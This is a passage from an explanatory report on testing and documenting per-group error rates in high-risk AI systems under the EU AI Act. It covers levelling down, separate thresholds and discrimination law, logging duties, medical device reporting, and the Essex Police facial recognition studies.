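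Many methods make results worse for the better-served group because they look for equality with the smallest loss of overall accuracy. A model's predictions are least certain in borderline cases, so changing them there reduces accuracy only slightly. Changing borderline predictions in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other, loses less accuracy than changing more confident predictions in the worse-served group alone. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that part of the improvement in both came from worse results for the better-served group. Readers can't see this in a report that gives only the gap.

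How often a fix lowers accuracy for both groups seems to depend on the data. On CelebA, Zietlow and colleagues found that the established methods they tested reduced accuracy for both the worse-served and better-served groups. Large image models make almost no mistakes on their training pictures, so a penalty on the gap has little to correct during training, and the gap appears only on new pictures. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites a similar finding in medical imaging. The gap can also widen when accuracy improves for the worse-served group. In one comparison by Zietlow and colleagues, synthetic faces raised that group's accuracy slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in false negative rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the better model.

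Results are more encouraging for tables of personal data, which most credit and welfare models use. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for reducing bias on 32 tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk. In every task, a positive was the favourable outcome. The worse-served group's false negative rate fell significantly in 55.5% of the 256 comparisons and rose in only 4.3%, but the better-served group's rate rose in 50.8%. With reweighting, the average false negative rate fell from 39.5% to 33.9% for the worse-served group and rose from 29.6% to 35.4% for the other.

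Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade, but some of the loss looks avoidable. When they applied the best method only to the worse-served group, that group did as well as before, the other group usually kept its original results, and overall accuracy was about the same. However, the gap stayed wider, and the model gave slightly more people the favourable outcome. That increase may be acceptable in bail decisions, but an employer with ten vacancies can't hire an eleventh person. The method also treats people differently according to their group, which may be unlawful.

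Levelling down has also occurred outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed its advertising system to reduce demographic differences in who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the settlement's measure of these differences but raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer advertisements for opportunities. The settlement concerned who saw the advertisements, not error rates, but a rule about error gaps could have the same effect.

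Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead, such as requiring the software to catch at least 85% of cancers in each. A developer then gains nothing by making one group's results worse. But a minimum alone would allow 86% for one group and 99% for another, so it is best to report the gap as well.

### Searching for a fairer model with the same accuracy

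A developer can sometimes narrow the gap without losing accuracy. Two models can each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 people, but one makes 80 of them on women and the other makes 50. Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate but different models "model multiplicity". *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of a linear model and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), which can be equally accurate but reach their predictions in quite different ways. A developer can train many versions with different settings or input data, discard the less accurate ones and choose the one with the smallest gap from the rest.

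American law gives companies a reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives. In a disparate impact case, a company can defend a practice by showing that it serves a business purpose. As *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, the claimant can then point to an alternative that would serve the company equally well with less disparate impact. Courts applying EU law similarly consider whether an indirectly discriminatory practice was necessary.

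Retraining a model to search for a less discriminatory version looks promising in experiments. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that, on many datasets, retrained models varied much more in their selection-rate gaps than in their accuracy. It also provides a way to estimate the most that further retraining could gain, which helps a company decide when to stop. According to the paper, its results may not be representative of industry. A smaller gap in selection rates also does not guarantee a smaller gap in error rates.

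A developer who compares many models can also end up choosing one whose gap looks small only by chance. For example, 100 models might all have actual false negative rates of 10% for men and 15% for women. In a test with 500 qualified people of each gender, the model with the smallest measured gap would show almost none if chance affected each model's result independently. Models tested on the same people make many of the same mistakes, so this effect is usually weaker, but the developer should still test the chosen model on new people.

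### One threshold or two

If a gap remains after redesign, the next option is to change the threshold. For example, a fraud model might give honest people an average score of 40 in the first group and 45 in the second, and dishonest people an average of 70 in both. Scores follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The model therefore separates honest from dishonest people less well in the second group.

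| Threshold for first / second group | False positive rate, first | False positive rate, second | False negative rate, first | False negative rate, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 60 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 65 / 65 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 60 / 65 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 55 / 60 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 15.9% |

A stricter threshold of 65 for everyone flags fewer honest people in both groups and avoids the legal problem of treating the groups differently. But it nearly doubles the share of fraud that the model misses, and the ratio between the groups' false positive rates grows from about 3 to nearly 4. Users may also reverse the change, as British police chiefs did.

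Raising the threshold only for the second group equalises the false positive rates at 2.3%, but raises that group's false negative rate from 15.9% to 30.9%. In fraud control, the agency bears the loss from the additional missed fraud. In cancer screening, fewer healthy people in the second group would have needless follow-up, but almost a third of the group's cancers would go undetected. Thresholds of 55 and 60 also equalise the false positive rates, but they wrongly flag almost three times as many honest people in the first group.

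No pair of thresholds equalises both error rates here, but equalized odds processing can do so by changing some decisions at random. If the thresholds are 59 and 65 and a random fifth of the first group's flags are ignored, both groups have a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 30.9%. This is levelling down, because the second group gains nothing from the ignored flags.

### Are separate thresholds unequal treatment?

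If the threshold is 60 for one group and 65 for another, a claimant who scores 62 faces an investigation only in the first group. If the groups are ethnic, this looks like direct discrimination, for which EU law allows very few justifications.

One reply is that the two claimants are not in comparable situations, because the same score indicates different chances of fraud in the two groups. If 10% of each group is dishonest, a score of 60 means a 33% chance of fraud in the first group but only 17% in the second. This is a good argument for setting the second group's threshold about 3.5 points higher, at 63.5, where the chance of fraud also reaches 33%. The last 1.5 points of the adjustment equalise the error rates, but they also mean that claimants with the same chance of fraud are treated differently. If the scores were calibrated for each group, the argument would not justify any difference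 in thresholds.

Courts have disagreed about such statistical arguments. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted COMPAS's use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics.

Setting a separate threshold for each group could also be defended as positive action, which EU law permits to compensate for disadvantage. But in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference that allowed for exceptions in individual cases. Fixed group thresholds apply automatically, so they resemble the rule in *Kalanke* unless someone reviews individual cases.

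Article 4a of the AI Act offers limited help. Providers must delete the ethnicity data once they have corrected the bias, but separate thresholds require each person's ethnicity for as long as the system runs. The article also allows providers only to process the data, not to treat people differently. As Deman argues, the Act regulates bias as a technical matter and leaves the legal assessment of discrimination to existing law.

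American law is clearest on hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use "different cutoff scores" on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better. The city lacked strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone. This favours looking for a better model before release over adjusting results afterwards. Choosing a model by its racial gap still carries some legal risk, but every applicant then faces the same model and threshold.

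The case for separate thresholds is strongest in medicine. Some laboratories use different thresholds for men and women in blood tests for heart attacks, because healthy men tend to have higher levels of the protein that the tests measure. Separate thresholds are a poor first choice for ethnicity, and for hiring in general.

### Limits on use, training and withdrawal

Restricting a system's use reduces the number of people it harms, even if the ratio between groups stays the same. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Maryland lets police use face recognition only for specified serious crimes, that Montana and Utah require a warrant, and that Detroit's police need corroborating evidence before putting a matched suspect in a line-up. New York's police send searches to a specialist unit that can reject unsuitable pictures, but the police still wrongly arrested Trevis Williams,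 who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described.

Information and training come last in the Act's ranking, with good reason. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition software, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, disproportionately people of colour, with mugshots. Amazon replied that the test had used the default threshold of 80%, while its documentation recommended 99% for police work. A stricter default would have protected people even when users had not read the documentation.

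Staff still need training. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid did not warn its staff that its face recognition system could produce false matches, and staff followed, searched and expelled innocent customers. But the federation also cites evidence that people miss many of the software's mistakes, and that adding human judgement sometimes makes the result less accurate than the software alone.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the Act does not allow the provider to release the system. A deployer can also stop using a system, or a regulator can ban its use, as American regulators did when they banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores. When a system is withdrawn, the deployer goes back to the process it replaced. That process may have its own gap, so the deployer should measure the error rates of its staff too.

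### Testing again after a fix

Improving fairness for one protected attribute often reduces it for another. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 methods on data with two protected attributes, such as sex and race, and found this effect in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% with the worst method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Two methods that generate synthetic training data widened the other attribute's gaps by 37% to 110%, while five others, including the paper's own two, changed them by less than 5%.

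The new test therefore has to cover every group in the original plan, including combined groups. For each group, the tester should compare both error rates before and after the fix, at the threshold the deployer will actually use. This reveals levelling down, which can't be seen from the gap alone. The tester should also recheck precision or calibration, since a new threshold or new training weights can change what a flag or a score means. Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign. In the 2023 experiments, correcting for two attributes reduced accuracy hardly more than correcting for one, but had about twice the effect on the F1-score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases that a model finds.

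The new test should use people whose results did not guide the choice of fix, so it helps to set aside enough people from the smallest groups before trying the first fix.

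## Recording the results: technical documentation, instructions for use and logs

A provider must record the results of its tests, including any retests after a fix, so that others can check them. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a technical file for the authorities, instructions for the deployer and automatic logs of its operation. These duties start on the same dates as the testing duties.

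| Record | Required content on groups | Who may see it | Minimum time kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Accuracy for specific groups | Authorities and any notified body | 10 years after release |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Deployers, and for many systems the public | 10 years, as part of the technical file |
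| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | None | The provider or deployer that controls them, and authorities on request | Six months |

### The technical file

The provider must write the file before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on whom deployers will use the system, and the expected overall accuracy
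- the metrics for accuracy and for "potentially discriminatory impacts", and why the performance metrics suit the system
- the main characteristics of the test data, and how the provider obtained and labelled the training data
- assumptions about the people on whom deployers will use the system, and any trade-offs in the design
- test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible

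The word "all" means that if a provider tested five versions and found a large gap in three of them, it should keep all five reports, not only the two favourable ones.

Annex IV applies only "as applicable" to the system, and it doesn't name gender, ethnicity or any error rate. Accuracy by group, like overall accuracy, can hide differences in error rates. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 100 of each are qualified. It rejects 40 qualified women and 10 qualified men, and selects 20 unqualified women and 50 unqualified men. Accuracy is 94% for both groups, but the false negative rate is 40% for women and 10% for men. A provider that reported only the two accuracy figures could argue that it had met the wording of the annex.

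The market surveillance authority can get full access to the technical documentation and to the training, validation and test data. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess the system and other checks have proved insufficient. An equality body that can't tell from the documentation whether discrimination has occurred can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. Everyone who receives the documentation must keep trade secrets confidential, and the Act doesn't give the public access to the documentation. If a police, immigration or asylum authority builds its own system, the documentation stays on its premises, and only market surveillance staff with security clearance may read it.

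Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The July 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category. The form may become the usual one, since most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, according to the amendment. It should still cover accuracy by group, because the Act lets these companies simplify how they present the information but not omit any required element. Providers would be more likely to report accuracy by group if the form had a table with a row for each group, which would make omissions obvious, than if it had a single box for "accuracy". A small company's hiring software can reject as many people as a large company's, so the provider's size is a poor guide to how much detail the authorities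 need.

### The instructions for use

The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also describe known risks to fundamental rights and the human oversight the system needs. They have to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", a term the Act does not define.

A sensible reading is that group results are appropriate whenever a deployer could act on them. A benefits office that knows its software wrongly flags women twice as often as men could have a second official review those flags, or buy a different product. A provider concerned that its samples are too small could publish confidence intervals with the results. The technical file must include a copy of the instructions, so an authority can check them against the rest of the file. If the file records a large gap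 between groups and the instructions omit it, the provider will have to explain why deployers did not need to know.

Providers of most systems in Annex III must upload their instructions for use to a public EU database. If the instructions for hiring software include results by gender, a rejected job applicant or a journalist could look them up there. The database will not contain instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration or border control, so people outside the authorities will still depend on voluntary publication for results on police face recognition.

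### What a log contains

Suppose an investigator wants last year's false positive rate for women from software that flags benefit claims. The investigator needs these fields for each claim:

| Field | Why it is needed | Does Article 12 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Date | To select last year's claims | Only for remote biometric identification (start and end of each use) |
| Model version | An update can change the error rates | Not by name |
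| Threshold | A different threshold gives different error rates | Not by name |
| Input | To check its quality or run the claim again | Only for remote biometric identification, and only if there was a match |
| Score and output | To see whether the software flagged the claim | Not by name |
| Human decision | To see whether staff acted on the flag | No, but remote biometric identification systems must log who verified the result |
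| Later outcome | To know whether the claimant was entitled | No |
| Group label | To know whether the claimant was a woman | No |

For most systems, Article 12 requires only that the logs record events relevant to spotting risks and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Logs could hardly serve these purposes without the system's output, so providers will probably record it. Providers will also find it hard to leave out the model version under the draft European standard on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*. Its definition of traceability requires that an authority be able to verify from the logs that the system operated within its intended purpose and as the version the provider placed on the market.

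That is a different aim from measuring error rates. The draft gives "changes in accuracy of AI predictions" as an example of an event, but software can't detect a fall in accuracy unless someone supplies the right answers. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what logs would record under a related international draft, including error codes, failed operations and retries. A wrongly flagged claim produces no error code, because the software has worked as designed. Neither standard was final in June 2026 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). CEN plans to publish the European one in May 2027.

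The special rules for remote biometric identification only require the system to keep the input when a search has led to a match. An investigator would therefore lack a denominator for the false positive rate, as South Wales Police did in the *Bridges* case. For retrospective searches by police, however, Article 26 of the Act requires officers to document every use in the relevant police file, so an authority should at least be able to count the searches.

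Providers and deployers need to keep logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer. If an investigator asks in December for January's logs, they may have lawfully deleted them. CEN's draft would extend the retention period for systems that could cause irreversible harm, until people can identify the harm and trace its source.

### Getting the rate from a linked sample

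Suppose the benefits office has kept a complete log of 100,000 claims, of which the software flagged 10,000. The log alone gives a flag rate of 10%. If the office adds each claimant's gender, it can see that about 5,000 of the flags were on women, but all of those flags could be right or all could be wrong. Only the outcomes can settle that, and the office doesn't need them for all 100,000 people. It can do the following:

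1. Draw 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged claims at random from the log.
2. Take each person's gender from the claim form, or ask for it.
3. Have officials who can't see the flag establish whether each person was entitled.
4. Join the answers to the log by claim number, and weight each claim by the number it represents.

| | Entitled women in the sample | Claims each one represents | Estimated total |
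|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 460 | 90 | 41,400 |

The false positive rate for women is 3,000 of 44,400, or 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.0% to 7.5%. If the sample also contains 200 flagged and 500 unflagged men who were entitled, the rate for men is 2,000 of 47,000, or 4.3%.

This works only if the log records which version and threshold applied to each claim. Otherwise, the result may be an average of two quite different systems. The result also depends on who answers. People who were needlessly investigated may be less willing to tell the office their ethnicity, so the office should compare response rates for flagged and unflagged claims. Drawing a sample every few months, before the office deletes the logs, avoids the retention problem.

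### A one-page entry for a per-group result

Here is an invented entry for the same kind of software. A provider could include it in the technical documentation and, without the signature, in the instructions for use.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Claim screening software, version 4.2 |
| Threshold | Flags scores of 0.60 or above, for everyone |
| Test population | Random sample of 2027 claims in two cities, with extra Black and Roma claimants |
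| Right answers | Two officials checked each claim without seeing the score |
| Group labels | Claimants' own answers (11% did not answer) |
| Limit, set beforehand | No group's false positive rate more than 3 points above that of white men, with the whole 95% interval below the limit |
| Result | Fail: the gap for Black women is 5.0 points (2.8 to 7.2) |
| Too few to judge | Roma women |
| Not tested | Asian claimants, Roma men, people of mixed ethnicity, claimants outside the two cities |
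| Action | Version 4.2 not released; see the report on version 4.3 |
| Signed | Name, role and date |

| Group | Entitled people wrongly flagged | False positive rate (95% interval) | Unentitled people missed | False negative rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 100 of 2,000 | 5.0% (4.1–6.0) | 60 of 300 | 20% (16–25) |
| White men | 80 of 2,000 | 4.0% (3.2–5.0) | 66 of 300 | 22% (18–27) |
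| Black women | 72 of 800 | 9.0% (7.2–11.2) | 27 of 150 | 18% (13–25) |
| Black men | 48 of 800 | 6.0% (4.6–7.9) | 30 of 150 | 20% (14–27) |
| Roma women | 6 of 40 | 15% (7–29) | 1 of 6 | Not estimated |

The counts are the most useful part, because a reader can recalculate every rate, ratio and interval from them. A rate of 9% might come from 72 people out of 800 or from one person out of 11. The list of untested groups matters too, because without it, readers tend to assume that a group missing from the results had no problem.

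Counts also help the provider comply with Article 4a's limits on keeping ethnicity data. The provider can delete each person's ethnicity when it has to and keep the totals for ten years. It may have to leave the smallest totals out of the public version, because people in a small town might recognise the one Roma woman whose false claim the software missed.

Much of this resembles a model card, a short summary that developers publish with a model. The original outline by Mitchell and colleagues, reproduced in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), has headings for decision thresholds, test data, and results for both single attributes and combinations of them. A datasheet is a similar summary for a dataset, and Annex IV calls for datasheets on the training data where relevant. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, points out that model cards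 only recommend reporting results by subgroup. It proposes "Fairness Cards" that would require these results, along with the model's settings and the variation in its answers between runs. Reporting this variation would be useful for hiring tools built on language models, which can give different answers about the same CV.

### What developers report now

Medical devices offer the best evidence of actual practice, because regulators and journals publish documents about them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it clears a device. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviews published studies of radiology products on the market. *Scoping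 review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the package inserts of radiology products approved in Japan. These inserts are close equivalents of instructions for use.

| Review | Documents | Results by sex | Results by race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 FDA summaries, to July 2023 | 49 (7%) | 17 (2.5%) |
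| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies, to November 2024 | 59 of the 453 that covered both sexes (13%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 package inserts, for products approved by the end of 2024 | 0 | 0 |

These figures measure only what manufacturers reported, and some may have tested more than they published. But a hospital choosing a product can use only the published results. At least three of the Japanese inserts gave separate results for different makes of scanner or X-ray machine. One product for finding lung nodules detected between 65% and 69% of them, depending on the make of machine. The manufacturers evidently knew how to report results by subgroup, but they did not do so for groups of patients.

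Higher figures in other reviews can be misleading, because it is much more common to describe who took part in a test than to give separate results for each group. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that summaries gave the sex of the people tested for 43.5% of the devices and their race or ethnicity for 15.5%. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found information on sex subgroups for 145 of 505 devices with a clinical study (28.7%), but this too may often describe only who was tested.

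How much could the missing results hide? Walston and colleagues give a formula for the lowest possible sensitivity in a group, which is the share of actual cases that the product catches:

lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of the patients

For one widely studied chest X-ray product, average sensitivity was 84% and women were 47% of the patients. If the condition was equally common in all groups and every missed patient was a woman, sensitivity for women would be only 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the patients, the same calculation shows that the product could have missed every case. The true gap is probably far smaller, but a buyer can't confirm this from the overall figure.

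The evidence is mixed on whether reporting results by subgroup has become more common. In the FDA summaries, the share of devices with such results rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 on. The FDA's 2021 recommendations on transparency and bias may have contributed. Walston and colleagues found no significant increase over time in published studies, and no sign that manufacturer sponsorship made a difference.

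Public model cards are no better, though most describe general models rather than high-risk systems. In a sample of 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that about 74% of 500 cards gave no information about evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting on bias had declined over time. Meta, for example, had described bias evaluations in some detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

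### Does documentation make providers test?

Supporters of documentation duties can argue that a compulsory form changes behaviour. A provider that must enter accuracy for specific groups has to measure it, leave a visible blank or invent a number. A named person has to sign the test report, and a provider that gives authorities false information risks a fine. The argument is stronger because developers publish little when reporting is voluntary.

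A complete file can describe an inadequate test, which is the main objection to relying on documentation. In the published analysis of its benefit advances model, the DWP described its method clearly and openly but included nothing on gender or ethnicity. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, separate controls, such as documentation and procedures, from tests, which measure what a system does. They consider the two complementary because controls establish who is accountable and tests provide empirical evidence. A provider can satisfy many controls without running the model. For instance, a checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions on whether the provider wrote the documentation before release and how often it is updated.

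Convincing documentation is also easy to produce. To build a set of examples for research, *AIReg-Bench* (2025) used a language model to write technical documentation from an extract of the Act, a short description of a system and a profile of how well the system complied. The model was instructed to give sober, concrete and internally consistent technical facts. A dishonest provider could do the same, and a reader would struggle to tell the result from the record of a real test. Even honestly reported figures may not be reliable. *Model Hubs and Beyond* compared the performance that developers reported with its own measurements and concluded that documentation alone was not a reliable indicator of performance.

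The objection is strongest where nobody outside the company reads the file. For hiring, credit and benefits software, the provider checks its own documentation before release, and an authority may never ask for it. Documentation duties will therefore probably produce more per-group tests, but not necessarily better ones. Detecting a weak test depends on the file including the counts, the threshold and the untested groups, and on an authority using its right to obtain the test data and rerun the test.

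## Testing again where the system is used

A laboratory result showing no gap in error rates between groups applies only to the people, cameras and settings in that test. If a deployer changes any of them, a gap can appear even if the model stays the same.

Error rates that were equal across groups in testing can diverge when a system is used in different conditions. For example, a skin-cancer model might miss the same small share of cancers in lighter-skinned and darker-skinned patients when it runs on well-lit photographs from a specialist clinic, but miss more in darker-skinned patients when family doctors use phones that underexpose darker skin. The people assessed can also differ. If a provider tests a hiring tool on recent graduates and an employer uses it to fill senior posts, the employer's applicants will have had far more career breaks, most of them taken by women. Deployers also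 change thresholds, as British police chiefs did in 2024. An update to the model can raise a small group's error rate while the overall rate falls.

### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

The best evidence for testing again comes from medical imaging, because researchers can run one model on X-rays from several hospitals. Even overall accuracy often fails to carry over to a new hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American institutions. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it ranked them correctly 93.1% of the time on new X-rays from those institutions, but only 81.5% of the time on X-rays from a third. They also found that a model could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly. Since pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than the other, a model could score well partly by identifying the hospital.

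In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether models that are fair at one hospital stay fair at others. They trained more than 3,000 models on about 377,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the disease, the training method and the attribute that defined the groups (age, sex, race, or sex and race together). They tested the models on other collections, including X-rays from California, Spain and Vietnam. Methods that stop a model from using demographic shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on the Boston data. But the models with the smallest gaps in Boston were often not the fairest at other hospitals.

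Suppose one hospital X-rays many of its women on a portable machine, which lowers their scores by 5 points, and the developer's correction in effect adds 5 points for women. This makes error rates equal there. At a hospital that X-rays everyone on the same machine, the correction makes the model flag too many healthy women. In practice, the patients, the equipment and the frequency of disease usually all change at once. Schrouff and colleagues (2022) studied failures of this kind in dermatology and in hospital records, and found changes more complex than most correction methods assume.

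Yang and colleagues did find a better way to choose a model, which is to pick the one that encodes the least information about patients' demographic groups. Such models tended to have smaller gaps at new hospitals, but not always, so a hospital still needs to test on its own patients. To distinguish a false negative rate of 10% from one of 20%, it needs about 200 patients with the disease from each group. A hospital that sees 15 such patients a month from its smaller group would need more than a year to reach that number.

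### Essex Police: the evidence at the start

Essex Police began using live face recognition regularly in August 2024. Software from the Israeli company Corsight compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist of about 2,000 people and alerts officers when a match scores 55 or more out of 100.

The force had little evidence about this software at this setting when it started. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, the force's own review, lists a short trial with police officers and the supplier's figures from American tests in 2022. Those figures put the chance of a false match between two photographs at 0.05% for white women and 0.11% for Black women. The software compares each passer-by with the whole watchlist. If each comparison were independent, 2,000 comparisons at 0.11% would produce a false match for 89% of Black women who walked past. The figures must therefore describe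 a much more lenient setting than the one used on the street. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* adds that NIST, the supposed source, held no information to support them.

An earlier assessment had a more basic fault. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex Police promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep error rates equal, but that the number came from a laboratory test of a different company's algorithm, NEC's.

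### A field study and a laboratory test that disagreed

The force then commissioned two proper tests. In the first, a field study in February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford. The second was a laboratory test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory ran the software on video from 2022 of 401 volunteers walking past cameras in London and Cardiff. These were the same volunteers as in its test of the national police database.

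| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Live deployments in Essex | Recorded video from five deployments elsewhere |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Watchlisted people found | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Difference by ethnicity | Black people found more often than white people, by about 10 points | 90.8% of Black and 87.6% of white people found |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |
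| False matches | 6 people, 4 of them Black | 7 alerts on 3 people, none of them white |

The supplier and the threshold were the same, but the algorithm may not have been. The laboratory names its version, Apollo 4. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes both studies as tests of the algorithm the force used, but gives no version for the Cambridge study. The other conditions clearly differed. The laboratory's watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, the weather was sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones. Even under these conditions, the share of people found ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

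Any of these differences might help explain why the software found 89% of people in one test and 51% in the other. In November 2025 the county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force to ask both research teams together why their results differed. In its later account, the force gave no explanation except that environmental conditions matter.

The two studies' findings on ethnicity conflict less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. In the laboratory test, the software found 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men. A direct comparison gives a gap of 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13. Choosing the two most extreme groups after seeing the results exaggerates such a gap, and more Black volunteers attended on the day with the best results. But the gap is in the same direction as the one Cambridge had already found. The laboratory also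 measured a 3.2-point gap between Black and white people at thresholds of both 40 and 55, and at 40 the gap was significant.

Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that a wanted person walking past the cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). Even if everyone on the watchlist is there for a good reason, the police would still catch one group more often than another.

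The force's claim that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification is harder to defend. In the Cambridge report, quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, Black people accounted for 23.8% of the observations but four of the six false matches, which the researchers called "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If the six matches were independent, four or more would involve Black people by chance about 3% of the time. With only six cases, the researchers seem right to call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive, but it is some evidence of disproportionate false identification.

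### Choosing between two gaps

Cambridge suggested lowering the threshold, which would find more of the people on the watchlist and might narrow the gap in who is found. The laboratory's results show what this would cost. These are its false positive rates, in percent, against a watchlist of 180,000 photographs:

| Threshold | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
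|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.24 | 3.14 | 4.34 | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 2.67 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 55 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. There were only seven false alerts at that threshold, so a significant result was very unlikely, and the group rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them. Given the pattern at lower thresholds, a gap probably remains at 55 but is too small for this test to detect.

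The disparity may also be too small to matter much with a short watchlist. The laboratory assumes that the false positive rate is proportional to the length of the watchlist. On that assumption, a system using a list of 2,000 would wrongly flag about 1 in 11,000 Black women at a threshold of 55 and 1 in 3,400 at 50. Both rates are well below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests.

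The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised Essex against setting the threshold below 50 or above 55. Lowering it to 51 would find 1.7% more people but raise false alarms by 0.23%, which Taylor thought was not necessarily worth it. The 0.23% figure appears to come from the 180,000-photograph list. On a list of 2,000 the increase would be about 0.003%, so the case for a lower threshold was stronger than the advice implied. The force kept 55 and says it favoured neither report, but 55 is the setting at which the laboratory found no significant bias and Cambridge found some.

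### The pause and the restart

Essex stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025. The public learned of this in March 2026 from an ICO audit, and the force then said it had stopped because of the Cambridge findings. Jennings also cites three false positives in nine days as a reason.

On its website, Essex Police attributes all four false positives up to the pause to poor-quality pictures. That explanation fits some of them, but the picture used for the last one was a large file showing a missing child from the side, and the match scored 75.46. In the laboratory, no false alert scored above 61, even with a watchlist about 90 times as long. None of the thresholds the laboratory discussed would have prevented this false positive.

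It is also unclear how rare the mistakes were. Jennings reports four false positives among 2,586,230 faces, while the website gives "more than 108,000" faces for the same 76 deployments. The larger number is more plausible, since the cameras scanned 39,401 faces on a single day in October 2024. At the laboratory's rate, however, that many faces should have produced about 50 false alerts rather than four. Perhaps the software counts one person several times, or operators dismissed false alerts without recording them.

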